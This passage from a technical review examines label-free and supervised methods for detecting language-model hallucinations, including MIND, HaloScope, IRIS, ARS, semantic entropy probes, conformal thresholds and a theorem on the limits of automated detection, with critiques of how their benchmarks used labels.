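Su and colleagues built a benchmark called HELM to compare the probe with human judgments. It contains about 3,600 sentences that six open models wrote as continuations of Wikipedia articles, and human annotators checked each sentence against Wikipedia and Google. MIND's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.52 with the human labels, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT did slightly better than MIND at judging whole passages by the chat version of Llama-2-13B. The paper also reports an area under the curve,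 but for several methods this is below 0.5 even though the correlation is positive, so it probably isn't AUROC.

MIND added about 3% to the time Llama-2-7B took to write a response, whereas SelfCheckGPT took about ten times as long as writing the response. But MIND needs to be trained on text from the model it will check. When another model had written the training text, MIND's correlation for Llama-2-7B's chat version fell from 0.49 to between 0.24 and 0.38.

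The pseudo-label measures whether the model predicted the next name in an article, not whether what it wrote is true. In an example from Srey and colleagues, a model continues an article about Marie Curie by writing that she was the first woman to win a Davy Medal. This is true, but the original article continued differently, so MIND labels it a hallucination. MIND can also make the opposite mistake, because a sentence can start with the right name and then make a false claim about the person.

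This label suits HELM well because HELM's sentences also continue Wikipedia articles. It suits mathematics problems and computer programs less well, since they may contain no names to match. *OpenHalDet* compares MIND with other detectors on many kinds of text, but trains it on answers marked correct or hallucinated because the Wikipedia labels were too closely tied to their original setting. The results it reports for MIND are therefore those of a supervised probe.

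### Finding unusual answers in an unlabelled collection

A company with a chatbot has huge numbers of answers that nobody has checked. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) try to sort these into likely true and likely false. They assume that most of the answers are true and that the false ones have hidden states further from the average.

They take the hidden state of each answer's last token and subtract the average over the whole collection. Then they find the k directions along which the results vary most. If f is the hidden state after subtraction, vⱼ is one of these directions and σⱼ is a weight that is larger for directions with more variation, the score is

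ζ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²

Answers that score above a threshold get the pseudo-label "hallucinated", and the rest get "truthful". A small neural network then learns to predict these labels. On all four datasets in the paper, the network detected false answers better than the score ζ alone.

Because the formula squares each term, the score depends on how far an answer lies from the average but not on which side it lies. This makes the labels sensitive to the base rate. Suppose that only one direction matters, that every true answer lies at 0 on it and every false answer at 1, and that the weight is 1:

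| Share of answers that are false | Average position | Score of a true answer | Score of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The labels are useless when 50% of the answers are false, and reversed when 90% are. Real hidden states are more scattered, so the method can still work at 50% if false answers are more spread out than true ones. But a set of answers from a weak model on hard questions could reverse the labels without any warning.

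An answer can also be unusual without being false. If a collection of trivia answers includes a few about programming, those may be furthest from the average just because of their subject.

Du and colleagues reduce these risks by choosing the layer, the number of directions and the threshold on a separate labelled validation set of 100 questions, which makes HaloScope lightly supervised. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. With the chat version of Llama-2-7B, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.622 for semantic entropy and 0.810 for the same kind of classifier trained on correctness labels.

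The small gap to the supervised classifier is impressive, but the test set had only about 200 answers. A different random split of the data gave 0.764. Training on smaller samples of 100 to 500 unlabelled answers gave between 0.730 and 0.761, with no clear trend as the sample size increased. The 100 labelled validation questions were a substantial addition to a full training set of only 512 answers. A supervised classifier trained on those 100 labels would have been a fairer comparison than one trained on all 512.

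The paper also compares pseudo-labels by using the same training procedure with labels from different sources. On TruthfulQA, labels from semantic entropy gave an AUROC of 0.660 and labels from a version of CCS gave 0.691, both well below the result with HaloScope's own labels. The classifier trained on semantic entropy labels still beat semantic entropy by almost four points, which shows that a probe can outperform the method that produced its labels.

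### Confidence after checking a statement

Srey and colleagues' method, IRIS, trains a probe using the model's own attempt to verify a statement. The model first reasons step by step about whether the statement is true and gives a verdict. The probe's input is the last-layer hidden state at the last token of this verification. The model also states a probability that the statement is correct, which is used as the pseudo-label.

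The training procedure allows for unreliable labels. If ỹ is the stated probability and ŷ is the probe's current prediction, the probe trains towards a mixture of the two:

t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ

With β at 0.8, a stated probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.4 give a target of 0.80. This lets the probe partly ignore a label that the rest of the data strongly suggests is wrong. A second adjustment, to the loss function, limits the effect of wrong labels. Srey and colleagues note that β needs careful tuning. They compared its values by accuracy on HELM, and measuring that accuracy requires labelled sentences.

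They used Llama-3.1-8B to check three sets of statements: True-False, HaluEval2 and HELM. True-False consists mostly of the simple statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected for SAPLMA, and HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 52.4% | 50.7% | 54.1% |
| CCS | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
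| Asking the model directly | 85.4% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| Asking it to reason first | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Supervised probe on the statement (SAPLMA) | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Supervised probe on the verification | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

On True-False, asking the model to reason first already gives 87.5%, and the probe adds less than three points. The gains over direct prompting are larger on the other two sets. The improvements over the best competing method given in the paper's abstract (3.2%, 7.0% and 10.2%) are relative increases, equal to 2.8, 4.6 and 6.3 percentage points.

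The last row is the most informative comparison because that probe differs from IRIS only in its training labels. Replacing correctness labels with the model's stated confidence lowers the score by 0.9 points on True-False, 6.2 on HaluEval2 and 9.4 on HELM. The pseudo-labels are almost as good as correctness labels when the model can easily judge the statements, but much worse when it can't.

The comparison with MIND is less fair. Srey and colleagues trained IRIS on 80% of each topic and tested it on the rest, whereas MIND's probe was trained on MIND's own Wikipedia examples and then tested on other data. The probe was also designed to use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, but here it was given Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for text written by people or other models.

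A probe can also score high accuracy without having learned much. On HaluEval2's open-domain questions, IRIS and both supervised probes scored exactly 93.22%, probably because about 93% of the test answers shared one label and all three methods gave that label to every answer.

The best pseudo-label depends on the data. Srey and colleagues also trained IRIS on SAR, an uncertainty score that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for meaning. This lowered accuracy on True-False from 90.4% to 73.9% but raised it on HaluEval2 from 70.6% to 74.4%. Without marked answers, a user could not tell in advance which label to use.

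Stated confidence can also fail completely. When the researchers added "I think the answer is false" to the confidence prompt, or showed the model examples that all ended in "False", the stated probabilities all fell to zero, and a probe can't learn from identical labels. The hidden states were affected much less. When the researchers added the same misleading text to the verification prompt but kept the original labels, accuracy on True-False fell only to 88% or 89%. IRIS did better than direct prompting on two sets of mathematics questions, but a poorly worded confidence prompt again produced zeros for most answers. The pseudo-label measures the confidence the model states when asked to check a statement, and a change of subject or wording can change that without changing whether the statement is true.

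### Answer stability in reasoning models

The working that a reasoning model writes before its answer is called a trace. Two traces can differ greatly and lead to the same answer, so a probe may learn features of the writing that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, try to make the relevant information easier to find. Their method, ARS, works in five steps:

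1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. The researchers return to the last token of the trace, add random noise to its hidden state, and let the model write the answer again. They do this six times.
3. The same model judges whether each new answer means the same as the original.
4. A linear map learns to convert each answer's hidden state into a new vector, so that answers that agree end up close together and answers that disagree end up far apart.
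5. An existing detector reads the new vector.

For each original answer, the map minimises

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original answer and an answer that agrees with it, and each s⁻ is the same measure for an answer that disagrees. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. If s⁺ is 0.9, the only disagreeing answer has a similarity of 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the loss is 0.02. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69. When all six new answers agree with the original, there is no s⁻ and the loss is zero, so the map learns only when at least one new answer disagrees.

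The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, before and after shaping. MATH-500, like GSM8K, is a set of mathematics problems.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (no shaping) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| HaloScope | 0.58 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| Supervised probe | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.78 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.78 |
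| "CCS" | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.59 → 0.89 | 0.58 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.79 |

Shaping helped every detector on every dataset. The supervised probe gives the clearest evidence, because it had the same correctness labels before and after. With a DeepSeek reasoning model, though, the supervised probe scored 0.49 on TriviaQA before shaping and 0.87 after. A probe with more than 7,000 labelled examples shouldn't do worse than chance, so something probably went wrong in training that baseline.

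Labels enter the method at several points:

| Stage | Does it use answers marked right or wrong? |
|---|---|
| Making new answers and training the map | No |
| Choosing the layer, noise level, τ and other settings | Apparently, on 100 validation examples |
| Supervised probe | Yes |
| HaloScope | Yes, to choose its settings and which end of the scale means "false" |
| "CCS" | Unclear |

The scores depend heavily on the settings. On TruthfulQA, the "CCS" version scored 0.87 with τ at 0.1 and 0.64 with τ at 0.5, while the supervised probe did best at 0.5. Halving the number of examples in each training step, from 128 to 64, lowered the "CCS" score to 0.69. The noise level also has to be right. At the level Zhang and colleagues chose, a question about chilli peppers produced a reworded answer, but at a somewhat higher level the answer was in Chinese. The best level would probably change for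 another model, because its hidden states may be larger or smaller.

Relying on so few labels is risky. On a different random split of TruthfulQA, HaloScope's AUROC before shaping was 0.34, far enough below 0.5 to suggest that the validation examples had led the method to treat the wrong end of its scale as the hallucinated one.

Zhang and colleagues list the "CCS" version as unsupervised, but they train it on pairs of "positive" and "negative" hidden states using binary cross-entropy, which needs a target for each example, rather than the loss that Burns and colleagues designed. They don't explain how they decide which states are positive and which are negative. If they use correctness labels, the detector is supervised. They also keep the best of ten training runs, which would require labels too if they choose it by detection performance.

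The test may differ too, because the "CCS" version scores differences between pairs instead of single answers. Before shaping, this version had a lower AUROC on TruthfulQA than the supervised probe (0.67 against 0.79) but a much higher AUC-PR (0.78 against 0.55). Since AUC-PR depends on the base rate, the two detectors may have been tested on different mixes of answers. The highest scores in the paper are therefore weak evidence for label-free detection.

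The pseudo-label in ARS measures stability, meaning how often an answer survives the noise. The paper includes a proof that limits the error of a supervised probe on the shaped vectors. In simplified form, the limit is

error ≤ C(1 − η) + e

where C is a constant, η is the probability that an agreeing answer lies closer to the original than a disagreeing one, and e is the error of the best detector that uses stability alone. Better shaping increases η but can't change e, which depends on how well stability predicts truth in the data.

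To check that e is small, Zhang and colleagues classified Qwen3-8B's answers on GSM8K by stability alone, with 80.7% accuracy. This doesn't establish much without the model's own accuracy, because if the model solved 80.7% of the problems, labelling every answer correct would score the same.

Adding the noise after the trace also means that stability can miss mistakes in the trace itself. If the model makes an arithmetic error early on, the trace may lead to the same wrong total every time. Semantic entropy is more likely to catch the error, because the model reasons afresh for each sample. Even so, ARS improved Qwen3-8B's supervised probe by 11 or 12 points on mathematics and only 5 on the factual questions. This may be because the model's answers are less stable on harder problems, so the map learns to recognise difficulty.

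## Why label-free detectors might transfer better, and what could stop them

The case for label-free detection is that a rule learned from marked answers is likely to break when the data change. Farquhar and colleagues put it briefly in the *Nature* paper: supervised methods learn the patterns in a set of examples and assume that future questions will follow the same patterns. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

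1. A supervised detector can learn cues that predict errors only in its training questions.
2. Uncertainty is a property of the model, not of any dataset, so a detector can measure it whatever the question.
3. A score with no fitted parameters has nothing to misfit.
4. Answers that the model is uncertain about are more often wrong, in a new domain as in the old one.

If all four hold, a label-free detector should lose less performance than a supervised one when the data change, but it could still perform worse. For example, a supervised detector whose AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.70 is still more useful than a label-free one that scores 0.60 on every dataset.

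A probe trained on labelled examples could plausibly learn cues that only work on data like its training set. Suppose a model gets most geography questions right and most pop music questions wrong. A probe trained on these questions can score well just by recognising pop music, which won't help with questions about enzymes.

Only some label-free detectors have no fitted parameters. Average token probability has none. Semantic entropy has no weights fitted to right and wrong answers, but it relies on an entailment model, which was trained on other data and can misjudge unfamiliar text. Semantic entropy probes do have fitted weights. For short answers from Llama-2-7B, Kossen and colleagues combined five layers of 4,096 numbers each, so they fitted 20,480 weights to 2,000 examples. Their accuracy probes had the same number of weights, so if entropy probes transfer better, the main reason must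 be what they learn to predict.

### Two explanations for better transfer

Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why their entropy probes did better than accuracy probes on new datasets.

One explanation for why label-free detectors might transfer better is that uncertainty arises inside the model, so hidden states should reveal it more clearly than they reveal correctness, which depends on outside facts and imperfect grading. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) describes one automatic grader that accepted "2001" where the answer key had "2001 fiscal year", and another that rejected it. In support of this explanation, Kossen and colleagues found that probes predicted whether entropy was high or low more accurately than whether answers were right or wrong when the training and test questions came from the same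 dataset.

An easier target should also help on familiar questions, but the two kinds of probe were about equally good at finding wrong answers there. A target can also be easy to predict for an unhelpful reason. On BioASQ, for example, a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising a yes-or-no question.

The other explanation is that accuracy probes learn features specific to their training data, such as whether a question is about a subject the model knows poorly, while entropy probes detect something more general, such as a failure to recall the relevant facts. This explanation better fits a gap that appears only on new data. But the model's answers probably vary more on subjects it knows poorly, so an entropy probe could learn the same cue.

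Entropy probes may transfer better than accuracy probes partly because they aren't trained to detect confident errors. When a model confidently repeats a myth, its low uncertainty doesn't reveal the error, so an accuracy probe may have to rely on the subject or wording to classify the answer correctly. An entropy probe learns to treat the answer as safe, so it doesn't need such a cue. Kossen and colleagues left testing their explanations to future work.

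### When uncertainty doesn't mean error

The step from "uncertain" to "wrong" is the weakest part of the argument. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas, so a model whose answers to it vary may still know the subject well.

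Tomov and colleagues describe the right answers to a question by a distribution p\*, which gives each one a probability, and the model's answers by a distribution p. Then

cross-entropy(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the correct answers, which measures how ambiguous the question is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution p is from the correct one, and is zero if they match. A detector should respond to the second term, but repeated sampling provides information only about p.

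If there is one right answer, the first term is zero and the second is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a mismatch. With two possible answers, for example, an entropy of at least 0.5 nats means the model gives neither answer, including the right one, a probability above about 80%.

Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee, because the model may be sure of the wrong answer. In simplified form, Tomov and colleagues prove that

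P(top answer is right, given low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / [−q ln(1 − γ)]

Here γ is the lowest probability the top answer can have when entropy is low, q is the share of questions with low entropy, and L is the model's average loss, the mean of −ln of the probability it gives to the right answer. Suppose "low" means 0.2 nats or less, which makes γ about 95%, and 80% of questions have low entropy. If L is 0.3, at least 87% of the low-entropy answers are right. If L rises to 1.2 in a harder domain, the guaranteed share falls to 50%. The link between consistency and correctness therefore depends on how much probability the model gives to right answers in the new domain.

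When a question can have several right answers, even high entropy no longer guarantees a mismatch. Suppose a model divides its answers evenly among three drugs. The mismatch is zero if all three are equally good answers, and ln 3, or about 1.10, if only one is right. The sampled answers look the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only p can distinguish them.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated p\* for real questions by counting how often facts occur together in text. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they got 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. On such questions, existing methods were close to random. But Tomov and colleagues measured the model's divergence from p\*, which isn't the same as error. A model that always says "Elsa" is never wrong, yet its divergence is infinite because it gives "Anna" no probability.

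Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the detection of wrong answers more directly. They trained a small network on marked answers to turn each of six uncertainty scores into a prediction of error. The predictions worked better on unambiguous questions. Error rates rose with semantic entropy on these questions, but were similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones.

The researchers measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which rescales the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) so that random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. With Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy scored 0.64 on TriviaQA, 0.42 on a set of often ambiguous Google queries (AmbigQA), and 0.09 on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence (NCQA). On NCQA, the grader accepted either answer to an ambiguous question, so disagreement between the model's answers to those questions could never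 indicate an error. However, the NCQA score is based on only eight wrong answers, and the three datasets differ in more than ambiguity.

One example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Valid answers include 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). The predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of error at 74%. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered it to 0%. This correction needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, so the method again depends on labels, though of a different kind.

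Ambiguity is common even in standard tests. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous but, judging by their accuracy figures, their automatic labelling marked nearly half as ambiguous. Some of the extra disagreement on ambiguous questions does reflect wrong answers. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-14B got 50% of the ambiguous questions right and 55% of the clear ones, even though the grader accepted any valid answer.

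Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Uncertainty, as these methods measure it, therefore depends on the question as well as the model. Moving from trivia to treatment advice could produce many more false alarms, even if no fitted parameter causes them.

### Labels used behind the scenes

Researchers often use labelled answers when designing label-free detectors, which weakens the claim that these detectors have nothing that could be fitted to the wrong data. For example, Farquhar and colleagues used labelled answers to help choose entailment models, and HaloScope used them to choose its layer and threshold.

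Any difference in transfer between semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes could come partly from the choice of layers or training examples, rather than the training labels. For Mistral-7B, Kossen and colleagues used layers 28 to 32 for entropy probes and layers 12 to 16 for accuracy probes, because these gave the highest AUROC on familiar data. With long answers from Llama-2-70B, they also removed entropy-probe training examples between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, because this slightly improved performance. They didn't filter the accuracy probes' data, where filtering made no improvement.

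Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose settings using the same marked answers they used to report results for AmbigQA and TriviaQA, and kept the best score from each search. They warn that the scores may be optimistic, but say this practice is common in research on error prediction because the public versions of these datasets have no test answers.

Some of these uses of labels are more serious than others. Choosing between two entailment models gives a researcher two chances to fit the data, choosing one of 32 layers gives 32, and fitting 20,480 weights allows far more. But even a single choice can matter if the options behave very differently in the new domain. For a fair transfer test, researchers should therefore fix every setting before anyone looks at labelled answers from the new dataset.

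Other data can sometimes replace labelled hallucinations. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) includes a version of its detector that uses an entailment dataset to select attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. This version needs labelled examples of entailment but no labelled hallucinations.

### Ranking answers and deciding which to flag

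Even if a detector ranks answers equally well in a new domain, its warnings may become much less useful. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers as the share of wrong answers changes. The middle rows use the approximate error rates of Claude Fable 5.2 (13%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (7%) on the AA-Omniscience questions they attempted.

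| Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision (share of flags that are correct) | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 120 | 73% | 14% |
| 13% | 104 | 174 | 37% | 4% |
| 7% | 56 | 186 | 23% | 2% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 1% |

If the detector gives only two scores, "flag" and "don't flag", its AUROC is 0.80 in every row. A paper could therefore report perfect transfer while users in the new domain found that five out of six warnings were false. This problem affects both supervised and label-free detectors.

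The table's figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the detector still catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. Longer answers, more ambiguous questions or a different model can raise or lower all the scores, which changes both rates at any fixed threshold.

One way to set a threshold without labels is to flag a fixed share of answers, such as the riskiest 10%. This suits a company that can check only one answer in ten. But if 5% of answers are wrong, at least half the flagged answers are correct, and if 40% are wrong, the detector misses at least three-quarters of the errors.

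### What calibration needs

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use marked examples to set thresholds with a statistical guarantee. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, apply it to label-free hallucination scores. The idea is easiest to see with 99 answers known to be wrong and a target of catching 80% of errors:

1. Put the 99 risk scores in order, from lowest to highest.
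2. Set the threshold at the 20th-lowest score and flag anything above it.
3. A new wrong answer is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions in the order, and 80 of these are above the threshold.

Step 3 depends on exchangeability, which means the old and new answers could swap places without changing any probabilities. This holds if they are random draws from the same source. The method also needs marked answers, often many. Finding 99 wrong answers requires checking about 250 answers if 40% are wrong, but about 2,000 if 5% are. Farquhar and colleagues trained their supervised comparison on only 400 questions per dataset.

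This version uses only wrong answers, so its guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the wrong answers still get similar scores. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) limits false alarms in a similar way, using prompts known not to produce hallucinations. Neither guarantee fixes the precision problem in the table, where both rates stay the same. Predicting precision also requires an estimate of the new error rate, which could come from marking a random sample of answers.

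Other conformal guarantees cover all cases together and can fail when the base rate changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by changing the mix of labels in a test set. It recommends reweighting the calibration data if the new mix is known and collecting new data otherwise.

The detector's scores for wrong answers can change too. Wang and colleagues calibrated thresholds for LLaMA-3-8B on equal numbers of TriviaQA and GSM8K questions, then tested them on 100 different mixtures of the two. The share of errors caught was close to the target on average but varied widely between mixtures. Giving more weight to calibration questions similar to each new question reduced the variation.

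This correction still requires marked answers from every domain that might appear. If all the calibration questions are about trivia and mathematics, none will closely resemble a question about contract law. Wang and colleagues also prove their guarantees only for versions that identify domains with a sufficiently reliable classifier, not for the similarity method they used on language models.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that a conformal filter for false claims was not robust when the calibration claims came from a different source. A change of model can cause the same kind of problem, which *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines. With a label-free score, users may not need to train a new detector, but they generally still need labels from the new setting to set a reliable threshold.

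### A theorem about automated detection

A theoretical result from 2025 appears to favour labels even more strongly. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector that learns only from correct statements usually can't succeed, while one that also receives labelled errors always can. Both claims apply to a particular mathematical setting:

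- There is a countable list of possible worlds. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it, which learning theorists call a "language".
- One of these worlds, K, is the real one. The detector receives statements from K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears.
- G is the set of all statements the language model can produce. The detector can ask whether a particular statement is in G, or in any of the possible worlds.
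- After each new statement, the detector decides whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always correct.

The difficulty is that correct statements may never rule out a world in which more things are true. Suppose each statement says that a machine runs on a certain day. In one world the machine runs only on day 1, in the next only on days 1 and 2, and so on, and in a final world it runs forever. The language model claims that it runs every day. An opponent can then defeat any detector by a standard argument:

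1. Repeat "The machine runs on day 1" until the detector reports a hallucination. It must do so eventually, because the machine might have stopped after day 1.
2. Add day 2 and repeat that statement until the detector again reports a hallucination. Continue in the same way with day 3 and every later day.
3. Every day eventually appears, so the machine runs forever and the language model was right. But the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely many times, so it never settles on the correct verdict.

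Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a collection of worlds exactly when language identification is. Language identification, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, means working out which world is the real one, given only statements that are true in it. If an algorithm can do this, a detector can check the model's outputs against the world it identifies.

The proof in the other direction uses a detector to identify K. The algorithm discards any candidate world that lacks one of the observed statements. A candidate that contains all of K plus other statements never fails this check, so the algorithm gives it to the detector as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually reports a hallucination because of the extra statements. The first candidate on the list to pass both checks is the real world.

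Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible only when each world has a finite "tell-tale" set of true statements, such that no smaller world within it contains them all. The world where the machine runs forever has no such set, because any finite set of days on which it runs also fits a machine that stops later. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, which are patterns a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

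Karbasi and colleagues also give an example that seems mistaken. They say that detection is impossible when the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the smallest number in each set identifies that set, and that number eventually appears. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

Labelled errors make the problem much easier. The detector now receives a list of every possible statement, marked true or false, and checks whether the language model can produce any of the false ones. If the model can, the detector eventually finds such a statement in the list. In the machine example, learning that the machine does not run on day 6 is enough to show that the model hallucinates.

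This result provides little evidence about how well supervised detectors transfer. The successful method only recognises errors that someone has already labelled, and it works because the list of labelled errors eventually includes every error. In practice, a detector has to generalise from a limited number of labelled errors to new ones. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

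The theorem doesn't rule out detectors based on uncertainty either. The detector in the theorem can check whether the model can produce a statement, but not how often, and has no access to token probabilities or hidden states. It must also settle permanently on a correct verdict about the whole model. Semantic entropy only ranks answers by their risk of being hallucinated, so its success in the *Nature* experiments is compatible with the theorem.

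But uncertainty scores alone can't show whether a model's answers are true. If a model gave the same answers with the same probabilities in two worlds, and the answers were true in one and false in the other, every uncertainty score would be identical in both. *Position*, a 2026 paper that describes uncertainty methods as a form of clustering, similarly objects that they measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. Uncertainty can indicate error only if the model's training has linked the two, and checking that link in a new domain requires some answers marked right or wrong.

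## Tests on question sets and models the detector has not seen

In most tests on new questions, label-free detectors lose less performance than ordinary supervised ones. But almost any detector trained on one model's hidden states fails on a different model, whether or not its training used labels.

### Semantic entropy against a supervised classifier

In the best-known comparison, published in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google queries and elementary-school mathematics. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 model-dataset pairs.

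| Detector | Marked answers used per dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | None | 0.691 |
| Logistic regression on the final hidden state | 400 | 0.687 |

The regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, which is consistent with the argument for label-free detection. But it did worse than semantic entropy even when both came from the same dataset. The paper plots these two results separately, while its text gives only the 0.687 and doesn't specify which kind of training that figure refers to.

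This supervised detector was already outperformed on familiar questions, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a good one would lose on new questions. It had two handicaps. With Llama-2-7B, it had to fit 4,096 weights to 400 examples, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually separate its training data perfectly by using accidental patterns. It also used only the final hidden state, whereas Kossen and colleagues later found that accuracy probes for some models, such as Mistral-7B, worked best near the middle layers.

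Fixing these problems might not have been enough. Kossen and colleagues trained their accuracy probes on 2,000 short-answer examples, using five layers, but semantic entropy from ten samples still did better on questions like those in the training data.

Semantic entropy outperformed the regression, even though it can detect only confabulations and the regression could in principle detect any kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations are a principal category of error. But if the regression was bad at finding confident errors, its low score is weak evidence about how common those errors are.

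Semantic entropy and the regression also differ in more than whether they need labels. Semantic entropy, which needs none, uses ten extra answers to each question, while the regression uses one hidden state. The extra answers could explain the whole gap between the two detectors.

### Changing only the training labels

Kossen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their entropy probes with accuracy probes of the same type, trained on the same number of examples.

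The researchers call their transfer test leave-one-out, but according to their appendix, they train each probe on one dataset and test it on the other three. This is harder than training on three and testing on the fourth, the arrangement that one of their chart captions describes. The table shows the entropy probes' lead over the accuracy probes in AUROC points. A negative number means the accuracy probes did better.

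| Model and answer length | Lead on the same dataset | Lead on new datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 2.8 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Phi-3-3.8B, short | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | −0.5 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | −1.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, long | −2.0 | 6.2 | 8.2 |

On familiar data, the entropy and accuracy probes differ by only 0.3 points on average. On new data, the entropy probes score higher in all six settings, by an average of 7.4 points, almost entirely because the accuracy probes lose more when the dataset changes. This is the best evidence that the choice of training label affects transfer, because both kinds of probe use the same input and type of classifier.

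The choice of layers probably doesn't explain why the entropy probes did better on new datasets. Kossen and colleagues chose different layers for the two kinds of probe, but the entropy probes were also consistently ahead in a layer-by-layer comparison on Llama-2-7B. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only four datasets, all of short factual questions. The standard errors of the entropy probes' leads on new datasets range from 0.4 to 3.5 points, but they don't measure how the probes would do on a summary or a computer program.

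The sampling methods still did better than either probe on new datasets. One of them, P(True), had ten solved examples in its prompt, and Kossen and colleagues found that its performance usually didn't depend on which dataset those examples came from. So labelled examples don't always limit a detector to the dataset they came from. A few solved examples in a prompt mostly show the model what kind of judgment to make, whereas a probe has to fit thousands of weights to its examples.

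### Supervised detectors trained on several datasets

The usual way to make a supervised detector work on new questions is to train it on as many datasets as possible. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) evaluated this approach on Llama-3.1-8B with a leave-one-dataset-out test on TriviaQA, NQ Open, HaluEval and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

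They also proposed an addition to existing supervised detectors, called LaaB. It uses the model's own verdict on its answer, but allows for the verdict being wrong:

1. The model answers a question, then says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer is correct.
2. One detector learns from labels to predict whether the answer is wrong. A second learns to predict whether the verdict is wrong.
3. If the verdict was "Yes", the answer and the verdict are either both right or both wrong. If it was "No", exactly one of them is right.
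4. Training penalises the two detectors when their predictions break this rule.

For example, if the verdict is "No" and the first detector gives a 70% chance that the answer is wrong, the second should give a 30% chance that the verdict is wrong. Only the first detector runs after training, so LaaB adds no computation when checking an answer.

The scores below are macro F1, averaged over the four datasets. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. SAPLMA uses hidden states, Logits Lens uses token probabilities at each layer, and Lookback Lens uses how much the model attends to different parts of the text.

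| Detector | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 73.9 | 65.8 |
| SAPLMA with LaaB | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Lookback Lens | 72.0 | 67.0 |
| Lookback Lens with LaaB | 73.5 | 68.5 |
| Logits Lens | 68.2 | 63.7 |
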